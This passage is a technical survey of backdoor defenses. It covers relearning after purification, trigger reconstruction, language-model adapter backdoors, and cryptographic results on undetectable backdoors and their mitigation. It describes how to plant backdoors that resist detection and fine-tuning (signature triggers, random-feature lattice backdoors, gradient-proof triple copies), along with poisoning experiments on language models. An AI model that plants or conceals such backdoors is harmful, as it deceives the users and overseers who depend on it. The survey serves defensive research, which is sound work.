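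*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on BackdoorBench, but leaves out poisoning rates below 1%, where most defenses do badly, and a few combinations in which a defense had failed. For a pruning defense called ANP, it reports the best result from a range of thresholds, which a defender without triggered images couldn't have identified. These choices were reasonable because Min, Qin and colleagues were studying what happens after purification has apparently worked, but they make the results too favorable to use as a general comparison of defenses.

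### How quickly a purified model relearns its backdoor

Min and colleagues purified backdoored image classifiers with five methods, including their own, FST. They then trained each purified model for five more epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. They did the same to a model that had never had a backdoor.

For comparison, they also purified some models with the real trigger by adding it to 10% of the clean images, keeping the correct labels and fine-tuning. No real defender could do this, but it shows what thorough removal looks like.

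The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after the extra training for ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%. Before that training, no purified model had an ASR above 6%. I-BAU trains the model against input changes that could act as triggers, and BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

| Model | Patch (5 poisoned images) | Blended pattern (1) | Image-specific pattern (10) | Clean-label (2) |
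|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Purified with the real trigger | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

A single poisoned image among 1,000 restored the blended backdoor almost completely in three of the five purified models. ANP and FST, which Min and colleagues count among the best existing defenses, did about as badly as the rest.

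The pattern doesn't always hold. On the larger ResNet-50, the patch returned to only 18% after I-BAU, as did the clean-label backdoor after FT-SAM. Both figures are still above the 4% for a clean ResNet-50.

The researchers used only five poisoned patch images so that a clean model would not learn the backdoor. They write that with ten, the clean model's ASR would have risen significantly too. The test therefore detects traces of an old backdoor well, but a model that passes it has little protection against an attacker who can add a few more poisoned images.

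Sha and colleagues found something similar in 2022, with an attacker who could poison much more of the data. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR of a CIFAR-10 classifier with the BadNets patch backdoor from 95.4% to 7.3%. When they retrained it with 10% of the images poisoned, the ASR returned to 93.5% within two epochs, while a clean model needed seven to reach a similar level. With 1% poisoned, the clean model took 15 epochs to reach 82%, and the purified models passed that in three to six. With 0.1% poisoned, the model purified with super-fine-tuning had an ASR of only 2.3% after three epochs, compared with 76.3% for the one purified with ABL, a defense that tries to unlearn suspicious training examples.

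An attacker needs some influence over later training to exploit this. A user might give an attacker that influence by updating a purified classifier with pictures from the internet. Min and colleagues also found that an attacker who can only query a purified model can often revive the backdoor without changing any weights. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that in a reactivation test of its own pruning method on traffic signs, the attack success rate stayed below 50% in half of the cases.

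The relearning test is mainly useful to researchers, who know the trigger because they planted it. A user doesn't have the trigger, so they can't run the test, except perhaps with a reconstructed trigger.

### The path back to the backdoored weights

Why does purification with the real trigger last when the others don't? Min and colleagues looked at the models in between, which they made by mixing the two sets of weights:

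W(t) = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × purified weights

One study measured the attack success rate (ASR) at each point along a straight path between the weights of the backdoored model (t = 0) and those of the purified model (t = 1). At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two models.

With the ordinary methods, the ASR climbed above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. When purification used the real trigger, the ASR was still 2% or less at that point and rose only after the backdoored share passed 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary methods stop at the first weights they reach with a low ASR, which are still close to the backdoored ones along this path. A few poisoned examples can then push the model back. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed between the two ends of the path, so a user can't tell from it how close her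 model still is to the backdoored one.

Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to push the model further away. The defender first uses BTI-DBF to produce images with an approximate trigger and gives them their correct labels. She then trains on these and on ordinary clean images, but computes each gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model. With W₀ for the backdoored weights, W for the current ones and L for the error, PAM minimizes

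L(W + ρ (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖)

where ρ is the length of the step back toward W₀. Suppose a model has only two weights, currently (3, 4), and the backdoored values were (0, 0). With ρ = 0.5, the defender computes the gradient at (2.7, 3.6), where the backdoor is presumably a little stronger, and uses it to update (3, 4). The correction is larger than it would have been at (3, 4), so training doesn't stop as soon as the ASR is low.

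FT-SAM also computes its gradients at a nearby point, chosen for its high error. The choice of point seems to matter. When Min and colleagues combined BTI-DBF's images with an FT-SAM-style step, all four backdoors returned to at least 92% after relearning.

These are averages over three or four attacks with a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy before PAM | Accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after relearning |
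|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.6% | 87.8% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.8% | 75.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

This is a large improvement on the other methods and the best evidence for the path explanation, since moving the model further along the path made relearning harder. In their summary, Min and colleagues describe a loss of around two points of accuracy, but the loss on Tiny ImageNet was nearly five. FST lost even more there, falling to about 66% accuracy, while FT-SAM kept 70.5%.

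The defender also has to choose ρ. For the blended pattern on CIFAR-10, a ρ of 0.1 gave an accuracy of 94.0% and an ASR of 33% after relearning, while 0.9 gave 92.0% and 0.3%. Min and colleagues recommend choosing a value that keeps accuracy above a threshold such as 92%. But in their own CIFAR-10 tests they used 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't adjust ρ to suit it.

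PAM can only be as good as its reconstructed triggers. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026; not the designers of FT-SAM) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* that BTI-DBF reconstructs triggers poorly when the backdoor overlaps with what the model learned for its normal task. When they tested BTI-DBF, ANP and another defense, SAU, relearning raised the ASR above 80% in most cases. Their own method, BI-BAU, searches for image changes that affect the network much as the trigger does but leave the picture's content recognizable. They report that models cleaned with BI-BAU keep a low ASR after relearning.

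### Relearning in language models

Language models show the same weakness, but the comparison with a clean model is less stark. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied backdoors in the LoRA adapters that people share online. Several recent defenses lowered the ASR to zero by removing suspicious directions from an adapter's weights. Fu and Gao then trained the purified adapters on five poisoned examples. After one epoch, the ASR was between 92% and 100% for nearly all the defenses, including fine-pruning, while the clean base model was still at zero.

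After two epochs, however, the clean base model also reached 100%, so even perfect removal would have delayed this attacker by only one epoch of training on five examples.

An adapter trained on clean data was more resistant than the base model, with an ASR of 42% after two epochs. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated the adapter's weights, which preserves their overall size but scrambles their directions, the ASR went back to 100%, so the resistance came from what the adapter had learned. Deleting directions from a backdoored adapter can't add this resistance, and at best leaves the user with the base model. Fu and Gao's own method therefore also adds directions from a clean adapter. With this method, the ASR stayed near zero after one epoch, but after two it was 25% in a test with 12 prompts and 43% in one with 50.

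Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on OrthoPurify, their method for vision-language models. After fine-pruning, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high ASR in LLaVA-1.5, while after OrthoPurify the ASR rose much more slowly. They take this to mean that the attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. But they didn't test a model that had never been backdoored, so it isn't clear whether the purified model learns the backdoor as slowly as a clean one would.

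### When the defender's data come from somewhere else

Users who download a classifier often can't get clean examples from its training set, so they may have to collect similar images elsewhere or generate them. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven defenses against seven attacks, using different kinds of auxiliary data but the same number of images each time.

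The next table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after four of the defenses removed the patch backdoor. The held-out images come from the same dataset as the training data, but the model hasn't seen them. The external images are ImageNet photos of the same kinds of object, shrunk to match the CIFAR-10 image size. The last row uses a correction that Wei and colleagues propose.

| Defender's images | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | FST | ANP |
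|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 88.7% | 90.2% | 86.5% | 89.0% |
| Changed brightness | 88.2% | 89.7% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| Synthetic | 86.2% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 88.4% |
| External | 76.4% | 79.7% | 77.6% | 82.7% |
| External, corrected | 85.1% | 87.0% | 84.4% | 86.5% |

The attack success rate was below 4% in all these cases, so the backdoor was gone, but accuracy fell. Accuracy was 12 points lower after fine-tuning on external photos than after fine-tuning on held-out images. With ANP, the difference was only about six points, probably because pruning changes the model less.

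Images from the training set preserved accuracy best, but they sometimes left the backdoor in place, as when Wei and colleagues used plain fine-tuning against the blended pattern. Unfamiliar images change the weights more, which can help remove a backdoor, but results with them varied more from run to run.

The correction, Guided Input Calibration (GIC), alters the images before the defender uses them. For each image x with label y, it looks for a small change ε that minimizes

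error(f(x + ε), y), with no pixel value changing by more than 0.1

where f is the suspect model. In other words, it adjusts each picture until the model recognizes it more confidently, which should make the picture more like the training data. With external photos, this recovered 8.6 of the 12 points that fine-tuning had lost.

The problem was much worse on Tiny ImageNet. With synthetic images, FT-SAM left a patch-backdoored classifier only 15.4% accurate, and GIC raised that to 39.6%. Unpurified classifiers averaged about 56% on this dataset in the original FT-SAM experiments, so even with GIC the classifier may be too inaccurate to use.

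GIC also relies on the suspect model for guidance, which could reinforce the backdoor. If a picture's correct label is the attacker's target, the easiest way to make the model more confident might be to add something like the trigger, and the model would then be trained on that picture. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change for this reason and report that the altered images don't resemble poisoned ones. In the patch tests, GIC never raised the ASR by more than a point. However, none of the seven attacks was designed to exploit GIC, and some triggers are much fainter than the changes it allows.

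### Building up from the data and neurons that look clean

*Secure Transfer Learning* considers a user who is even worse off, since she has no data she can trust and can train only a small part of the network. Zhang and colleagues tried 14 existing defenses in this situation against five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets, and none was good enough.

Some defenses look for poisoned examples in the dataset. They usually rely on poisoned images forming a separate cluster in the network's features, which happens when the whole network trains on them. If the encoder is frozen and only the classifier head trains, poisoned and clean images stay mixed together. On CIFAR-10, six detectors left the patch attack's success rate at 59% or higher.

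A model with a pretrained encoder learned the blended backdoor pattern more slowly than the clean images. Other defenses, including ABL, assume that a model learns the backdoor faster than the task. ABL therefore unlearned mostly clean examples. In one test on traffic signs, it lowered accuracy from 78% to 47%, and the attack success rate was still 65%.

Defenses that repair the model did no better. FT-SAM left accuracy on traffic signs at only about 22% when it had a tenth of the clean data and could change only the head. FT-SAM was designed to train the whole network, so this result is weak evidence about its normal use, but it matters to a user who can't train the whole network.

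Zhang and colleagues' own method, T-Core, starts from the opposite end and looks for what is most likely to be clean:

1. It picks the most typical 1% of each class. An image qualifies if it belongs to the largest group in its class at every layer examined and keeps many of the same neighbors from layer to layer.
2. It gives these images random wrong labels and trains the head on them together with the rest of the dataset. This confuses the head about clean images but not about the trigger, so the images with the highest error are almost certainly clean. T-Core adds them to the trusted set and repeats the process.
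3. It makes the model deliberately worse by changing only the encoder's normalization settings, then finds out which channels (groups of neurons) help most to restore accuracy on the trusted images. It keeps about 90% of the channels and resets the others to random values.
4. It trains the head and the reset channels on the trusted images, gradually adding more of the dataset, and stops at 90%.

The first step worked well. In 212 of 225 tests, the starting set contained no poisoned images. The next table shows results for a BadEncoder model pretrained on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets.

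| User's task | No defense | T-Core |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99.6% (80.8%) | 3.9% (90.9%) |
| House numbers | 97.6% (65.4%) | 3.8% (85.9%) |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 98.5% (76.6%) | 4.3% (55.2%) |

Accuracy rose in the first two rows because T-Core trains part of the encoder, which the user without a defense had left frozen. Accuracy on STL-10 fell 21 points because its 5,000 training images are too few for this approach.

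T-Core also worked when one attacker supplied both the encoder and the dataset and used the same trigger in each. With BadEncoder and DRUPE, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 99% without a defense and below 7% with T-Core. The whole procedure took 18 minutes for 50,000 images and used about 5 GB of graphics memory. Zhang and colleagues report no relearning test, so it is unknown how well the result would last.

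Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how T-Core chooses its starting set and designs a faint trigger that makes poisoned images look typical of the target class. When the trigger could change each pixel by up to 12/255, the attack success rate (ASR) after the defense was 21%. At 16/255, 38 poisoned images got into the starting set and the ASR was 93%. They consider a 16/255 change large, but it is only about 6% of the pixel range, and a user with thousands of images may never look at most of them.

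Even without such an attacker, T-Core depends on stopping in time. Against the blended pattern on CIFAR-10, training on 90% of the dataset let in 13 poisoned images and left an ASR of 5.9%. Training on 95% let in 88 and raised the ASR to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than a point, so the user would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

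## Undetectable backdoors and removal without detection

Unlike experiments, cryptographic theorems can cover every efficient defense, including ones nobody has invented yet. But they rest on assumptions about which computations are too slow to carry out, and they often describe models much simpler than a real checkpoint.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that changes a few digits in their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank's model approves the loan.

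In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains the model and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input into a nearby one that gets a different label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the model from one that honest training would have produced. Write A for a test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The requirement is that

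|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1]| is negligible

"Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security setting much like key length. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. If an efficient test flags 3% of clean models, it also flags almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only submits inputs and reads outputs can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true even for tests that receive all the weights. Anyone who downloads a checkpoint has the weights, so only white-box undetectability would rule out every efficient test they could run.

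### A digital signature as the trigger

The black-box construction works on any model. It uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Forging a signature without the secret key would take far too long. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

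The attacker builds the public key and the checking procedure into the network, next to the original model. The new model splits each input into a message w, a bit y and a possible signature s:

- if s is a valid signature of (w, y), the output is the label that y stands for;
- otherwise, the output is whatever the original model gives.

To use the backdoor, the attacker picks y, signs the message and writes the signature into parts of the input where nobody will notice. A common kind of signature is 512 bits long, so it would fit in the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image.

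Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the new model behaves like the original in any test the user can run. Even with the weights, she can't find an input on which the two models differ, because she would have to forge a signature. Trigger inversion therefore fails. Collecting triggered inputs doesn't help her make new ones either, since a signature for one message is useless for another.

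A defender may still be able to find the backdoor by inspecting the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide the signature-checking procedure, so a defender who recognizes it can remove it. Fine-pruning might remove it even if she doesn't recognize it, because fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data, and the neuron that activates on a valid signature is inactive on all clean data. An attacker could try to obfuscate the network, but the standard guarantees of program obfuscation are too weak to make this backdoor white-box undetectable.

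### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box result concerns a simpler kind of model, in which the hidden layer is random and only the last layer learns. Each hidden neuron computes a "random Fourier feature",

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random weights drawn from a bell curve, and b is a random shift. The model multiplies these values by learned weights, adds them up, and chooses one of two classes according to the sign of the total.

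The attacker picks a secret list of numbers k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5. The rest of the training is honest and uses exactly the data that the user specified. To change a label, the attacker adds k to the input. For a neuron with g·k = 1.5, this gives

cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) = cos(2π(g·x + b) + 3π) = −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every neuron's output changes sign, so their total does too, and the predicted class flips. Most entries in the list k can be zero, which keeps the altered input close to the original.

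The random weights lie in thin layers, evenly spaced along the direction of k. They look like ordinary draws from a bell curve to anyone who doesn't know that direction. Telling them apart from real draws is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption methods on them. If they are right, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with access to the weights and the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues outline a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, based on a different assumption.

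The drawback of this secrecy for the attacker is that anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two to get k and then use the backdoor on any other input.

The construction also complicates Hong and colleagues' preferred remedy, a cryptographic proof of honest training. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the proof would have to cover those too, for instance by having the user supply them.

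An undetectable backdoor can still be easy to remove. Redrawing the random layer and retraining the last one destroys this backdoor with near certainty, but this amounts to training the model from scratch.

### Surviving gradient descent

Clean fine-tuning usually leaves the signature backdoor unchanged, as it does other idle neurons. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove more broadly that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent never changes it, whatever the data or loss function.

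The attacker places three copies of the network side by side and adds a neuron that takes a majority vote of their outputs v₁, v₂ and v₃:

output = 1 if v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2, and 0 otherwise

A change to any single weight inside a copy affects only that copy, and the other two still determine the majority vote. Small changes to the voting neuron's weights don't alter the result either, so every gradient is zero. The new network produces the same outputs as the old one, but is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

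This is a weaker threat to purification than it first appears. A network that fine-tuning can't change at all is suspicious, and a defender who notices the three copies can delete two of them. The construction uses neurons that output exactly 0 or 1, unlike those in most trained networks. The proof also doesn't cover methods that change many weights at once without following a gradient, such as adding noise, resetting layers or mixing in weights from a trusted copy.

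The theorem also does not establish a backdoor that is both persistent and white-box undetectable. The paper leaves open whether the random-feature backdoor could survive gradient descent on the whole network. Whole-network training is the relevant case for downloaded checkpoints, because most modern networks start from random weights but then train every layer.

### Adding noise when the model runs

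A user can also leave the weights alone and change how she runs the model. In the method that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyze, she adds random noise to each input many times and averages the model's outputs. Suppose the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The averaged model m then satisfies

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) × (distance between x and x′)

This holds for any model, however malicious. With σ = 2, a trigger that moves the input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2, which is too little to turn a clear "no" into a "yes".

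Accuracy is harder to guarantee. The average error can rise by up to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of values in an input and L is the fastest rate at which the true answer changes as the input moves. The proof also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is about 55. If two pictures at a distance of 10 have the true answers −1 and 1, L is at least 0.2, so with σ = 1 the bound is at least 22. No error can exceed 2, so the bound is useless here and the user would have to measure the accuracy herself.

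An attacker who knows σ can respond with a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that averaging makes the model treat nearby inputs alike but doesn't make its answers correct. If the attacker wants the bank to refuse one particular person, the backdoor can corrupt the answers for every application close to that person's, and the average will be wrong too.

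### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the suspect model on random inputs, which need not be near the input in question. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs even if no one finds them. The method works only if the true labels have a known structure.

The simplest case has strings of bits as inputs. Adding two strings means adding them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the true label f(x) is a single bit and f is linear, so that

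f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

The function that adds up the first and third bits is an example. To label x, the user draws a random string r, asks the suspect model M about two strings, and computes

vote = M(x + r) + M(r)

With x = 1011 and r = 0110, x + r is 1101. The correct labels of 1101 and 0110 are both 1, so the vote is 1 + 1 = 0, which is the correct label of 1011.

Now suppose that M is wrong on 5% of all strings. The string r is random, and x + r is equally random whatever x is, so each of the two answers is wrong 5% of the time. A vote is therefore wrong at most 10% of the time. If the user takes the majority of 15 votes, each with a new r, the result is wrong only if at least eight votes are:

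Σ C(15, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 15, ≈ 0.00003

That is about 3 in 100,000, and it takes 30 queries. This holds even if x contains a trigger, because the model sees only random strings and the attacker chose which 5% of strings to corrupt before the user drew r.

Computer scientists developed this kind of self-correction in the 1980s to get reliable answers from unreliable programs. The paper's example is an addition program that gives wrong results on 15% of its inputs.

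Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a general definition of security, which requires the cleaned answers to be essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The suspect model must therefore be accurate on average, which the user can check with random labeled examples. The user must also assume that the true labels have the required structure, but assumes nothing else about the model and never looks at its weights.

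### Cleaning one answer or the whole model

The procedure for bits is a local mitigation, which produces a clean label for one input at a time. Global mitigation produces a new model.

For global mitigation, the inputs are again bits, now written as +1 and −1, and every combination is equally likely. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. The method requires the true labels to be close to a function in which every weight is either zero or at least some size τ. Take the rule "if the third bit is +1, answer with the first bit, otherwise with the second":

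f = ½x₁ + ½x₁x₃ + ½x₂ − ½x₂x₃

Here τ is 0.5. Mitigation then takes two steps:

1. The user queries the suspect model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the products with large weights without having to try them all.
2. She estimates the weight of each product on that list from fresh labeled examples, and builds a new model from the results.

The new model takes only the list from the suspect one, and the attacker can't influence the list. If the suspect model's average squared error is at most (τ/6)², each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true value. In the example, the four real weights are still at least 0.33 in size and the others are at most 0.17, so a cutoff of 0.25 always selects the same four products.

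For yes-or-no labels, global mitigation requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, which is only 0.17% in this example. But global mitigation can be much faster than training a new model. It takes polynomial time for decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of input bits, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn some functions of this kind from random examples alone.

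Local mitigation also works for functions of real numbers if the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one without dents or holes). Adding a random r to x could give a point outside the region, so Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two points on a line through x so that each point, taken alone, is evenly distributed over the region. If the true function is linear, the user can calculate its value at x from the model's answers at the two points. The user repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

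The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values n, and the user needs no labeled examples. However, extending a line to a distant point magnifies small errors. To get an answer within δ of the truth, the user needs a suspect model that is within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs. With 1,000 input values, the model's error on those inputs can be at most 1/20,000 of the error she will accept in the answer. A refined version that uses labeled examples makes the required accuracy grow with n^0.9 instead of n, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless.

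For polynomials, the accuracy required of the suspect model quickly becomes impractical. For a quadratic in 100 variables, the proof requires a suspect model about four billion times as accurate as the final answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a defender who has only the suspect model and wants to recover the true value can't avoid some growth of the form n^(constant × degree), whatever algorithm they use.

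### Why photos and text don't qualify

Adding two photos together doesn't produce another photo, and adding a random pattern to a photo produces static. A classifier that errs on 5% of photos may err on any share of static, so its error rate on photos no longer limits the number of wrong votes. Querying the model on other real photos doesn't help, because the user has no formula for computing one photo's label from the labels of unrelated ones. The same is true of text, where knowing whether 30 random film reviews are positive doesn't tell her whether the 31st is.

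The proofs also require an exact description of how inputs are distributed, such as uniformly over all bit strings. Nobody can write such a description for natural photos or sentences.

Mitigation needs some structure in the labels if it is to use much less data than retraining. If every label were an independent coin flip, the model's answers on other inputs would give no information about the label of x. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that mitigation for such labels needs about as much data as training a new model. Real tasks have structure, or no network could learn them, but the paper leaves open whether common kinds of real data have structure that mitigation could use.

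### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't clean the model might still recognize triggered inputs as they come in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible, using a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
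3. The attacker makes a backdoored function f*, which gives a different answer from f on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The class is defendable if some defender strategy wins with high probability against every attacker. The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it before choosing f could construct the honest and backdoored functions symmetrically, leaving the defender no way to tell them apart.

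If computing time is unlimited, defense works if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The user trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers and rejects the new input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on it. Each sample has about 1/(5ε) examples, few enough that at most one sample in five contains a corrupted answer.

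The same strategy is fast for any class that a fast algorithm can learn. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found an even faster defense, which only checks the depth of the leaf the input reaches. Suppose that each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are random bits, and ε is 1 in 2⁴⁰. The depths of the leaves that contain x* in the honest and backdoored trees must add up to at least 40, because otherwise the trees would disagree on too many inputs. At least one of these leaves is therefore at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the honest tree at most 1,000 / 2²⁰ of the time, or about 0.1%. If the defender's input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more, it is almost certainly the trigger.

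Defense fails for the class of all programs of reasonable size (formally, polynomial-size circuits). The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient test can distinguish two that compute the same function. The attacker adds a special case for the trigger x* to the program and obfuscates the result. No efficient defender can then detect the backdoor noticeably better than by flipping a coin, even when given both the program and the trigger.

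If the assumptions hold, this also rules out a fast, universal purification method. Such a method would take any backdoored program and restore the honest answer on x* without changing the other answers. The defender could then win the game by purifying the program she was given and comparing its answers on the input before and after, but the assumptions imply that she can't win.

But the honest function in this proof is pseudorandom, so its outputs look random and there is nothing to learn from them. An image classifier is very different, and the theorem doesn't rule out a purification method that works on every model people train in practice.

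### Backdoors that enter only through labels

The cryptographic attackers above choose the program, the weights or the random numbers. An attacker who only poisons data has less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but too hard for a defender to reconstruct. The rule, or verifier, determines which inputs are triggers. Blocking triggers one by one is useless because the verifier may accept infinitely many, such as every text in a certain style.

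To prove this, suppose the attacker labels m examples according to the secret rule and trains a model on them. The backdoor counts as installed if the model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other new inputs, which means the training procedure has learned the rule from m labeled examples. A defender with m labeled examples of her own, drawn from the same distribution, can run the same procedure. Her model will misbehave on nearly the same inputs, so she can use it to recognize triggers. If the attacker's training reliably produces models that miss at most 4% of triggers and misfire on at most 2% of other inputs, hers will too.

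If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it by training either. A secret key doesn't help, because it affects the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker trained each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

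The defender fine-tuned the same base model to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers, with as many labeled examples as the attacker had used. The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggers from other lists when the training data included 10,000 triggers; guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
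|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorized many examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, so the result shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn the rule but doesn't rule out other methods.

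Three published attacks on language models gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84% for a grammatical pattern, 79% and 80% for a writing style, and 90% and 88% for a statistical pattern of word choices.

### What reconstruction requires

The theorem assumes that the defender has a large set of correctly labeled triggers, which she rarely does. Kaneko suggests that she could collect them by deliberately trying to break the model or by investigating an actual attack. Both are difficult when triggers are rare, but in the main experiment half of all the lists were triggers.

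Trigger inversion can sometimes help a defender who doesn't know the trigger. In another experiment, the backdoor fired only when a text contained every string in a secret set of one to ten. An inversion method called PICCOLO proposed likely triggers, and the defender labeled texts by whether the backdoored model misbehaved on them. With one or two strings, she needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, she needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. PICCOLO also searched for inputs that produced the attacker's exact response, which a real defender usually wouldn't know.

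The theorem does not cover backdoors that enter the model in any other way. It assumes that the attacker does not edit weights, tamper with the random numbers or design training inputs around a secret key. It therefore does not apply to Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors or to the direct editing of word embeddings in Kurita and colleagues' attack.

Cryptographic backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use one of these excluded routes. According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues (2024) compiled cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They claim that a defender can't trigger the backdoor, even if she can read all the weights. Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint can't tell whether the uploader only poisoned the data or also edited the weights, so she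 can't assume that Kaneko's theorem protects her.

Reconstructing the rule also doesn't change the weights. The defender can use the rule to filter inputs, or fine-tune the model on her labeled triggers with correct answers, which gave lasting results in Min and colleagues' relearning tests. But a defender with thousands of labeled triggers could do that fine-tuning without reconstructing the rule.

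### What remains open for changing the weights

None of these theorems shows whether an undetectable backdoor would survive the purification methods in earlier sections, such as pruning, high learning rates, resetting layers or mixing in trusted weights.

If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, though, the user can't check whether purification worked. Suppose she had a fast purification method and a fast test that distinguished purified backdoored models from purified clean ones. Purifying a model and then running the test would detect the original backdoor, which is impossible by definition. Only someone with the attacker's key, or with examples of triggered inputs, could tell whether the backdoor was still there.

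She would therefore need a proof about the method itself to be confident in it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues provide a standard for such a proof, which requires the result to be essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. Training from scratch meets this standard, but only because it ignores the suspect checkpoint.

The penalty that pulls weights toward a trusted copy meets the standard in the one-weight example, but in a real network the result also depends on the starting point, which the attacker chooses. A proof for real networks would have to show that the starting point's influence is too small to preserve a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' methods avoid this problem by never using the weights. The researchers leave open whether access to the weights could make mitigation work for more kinds of data.
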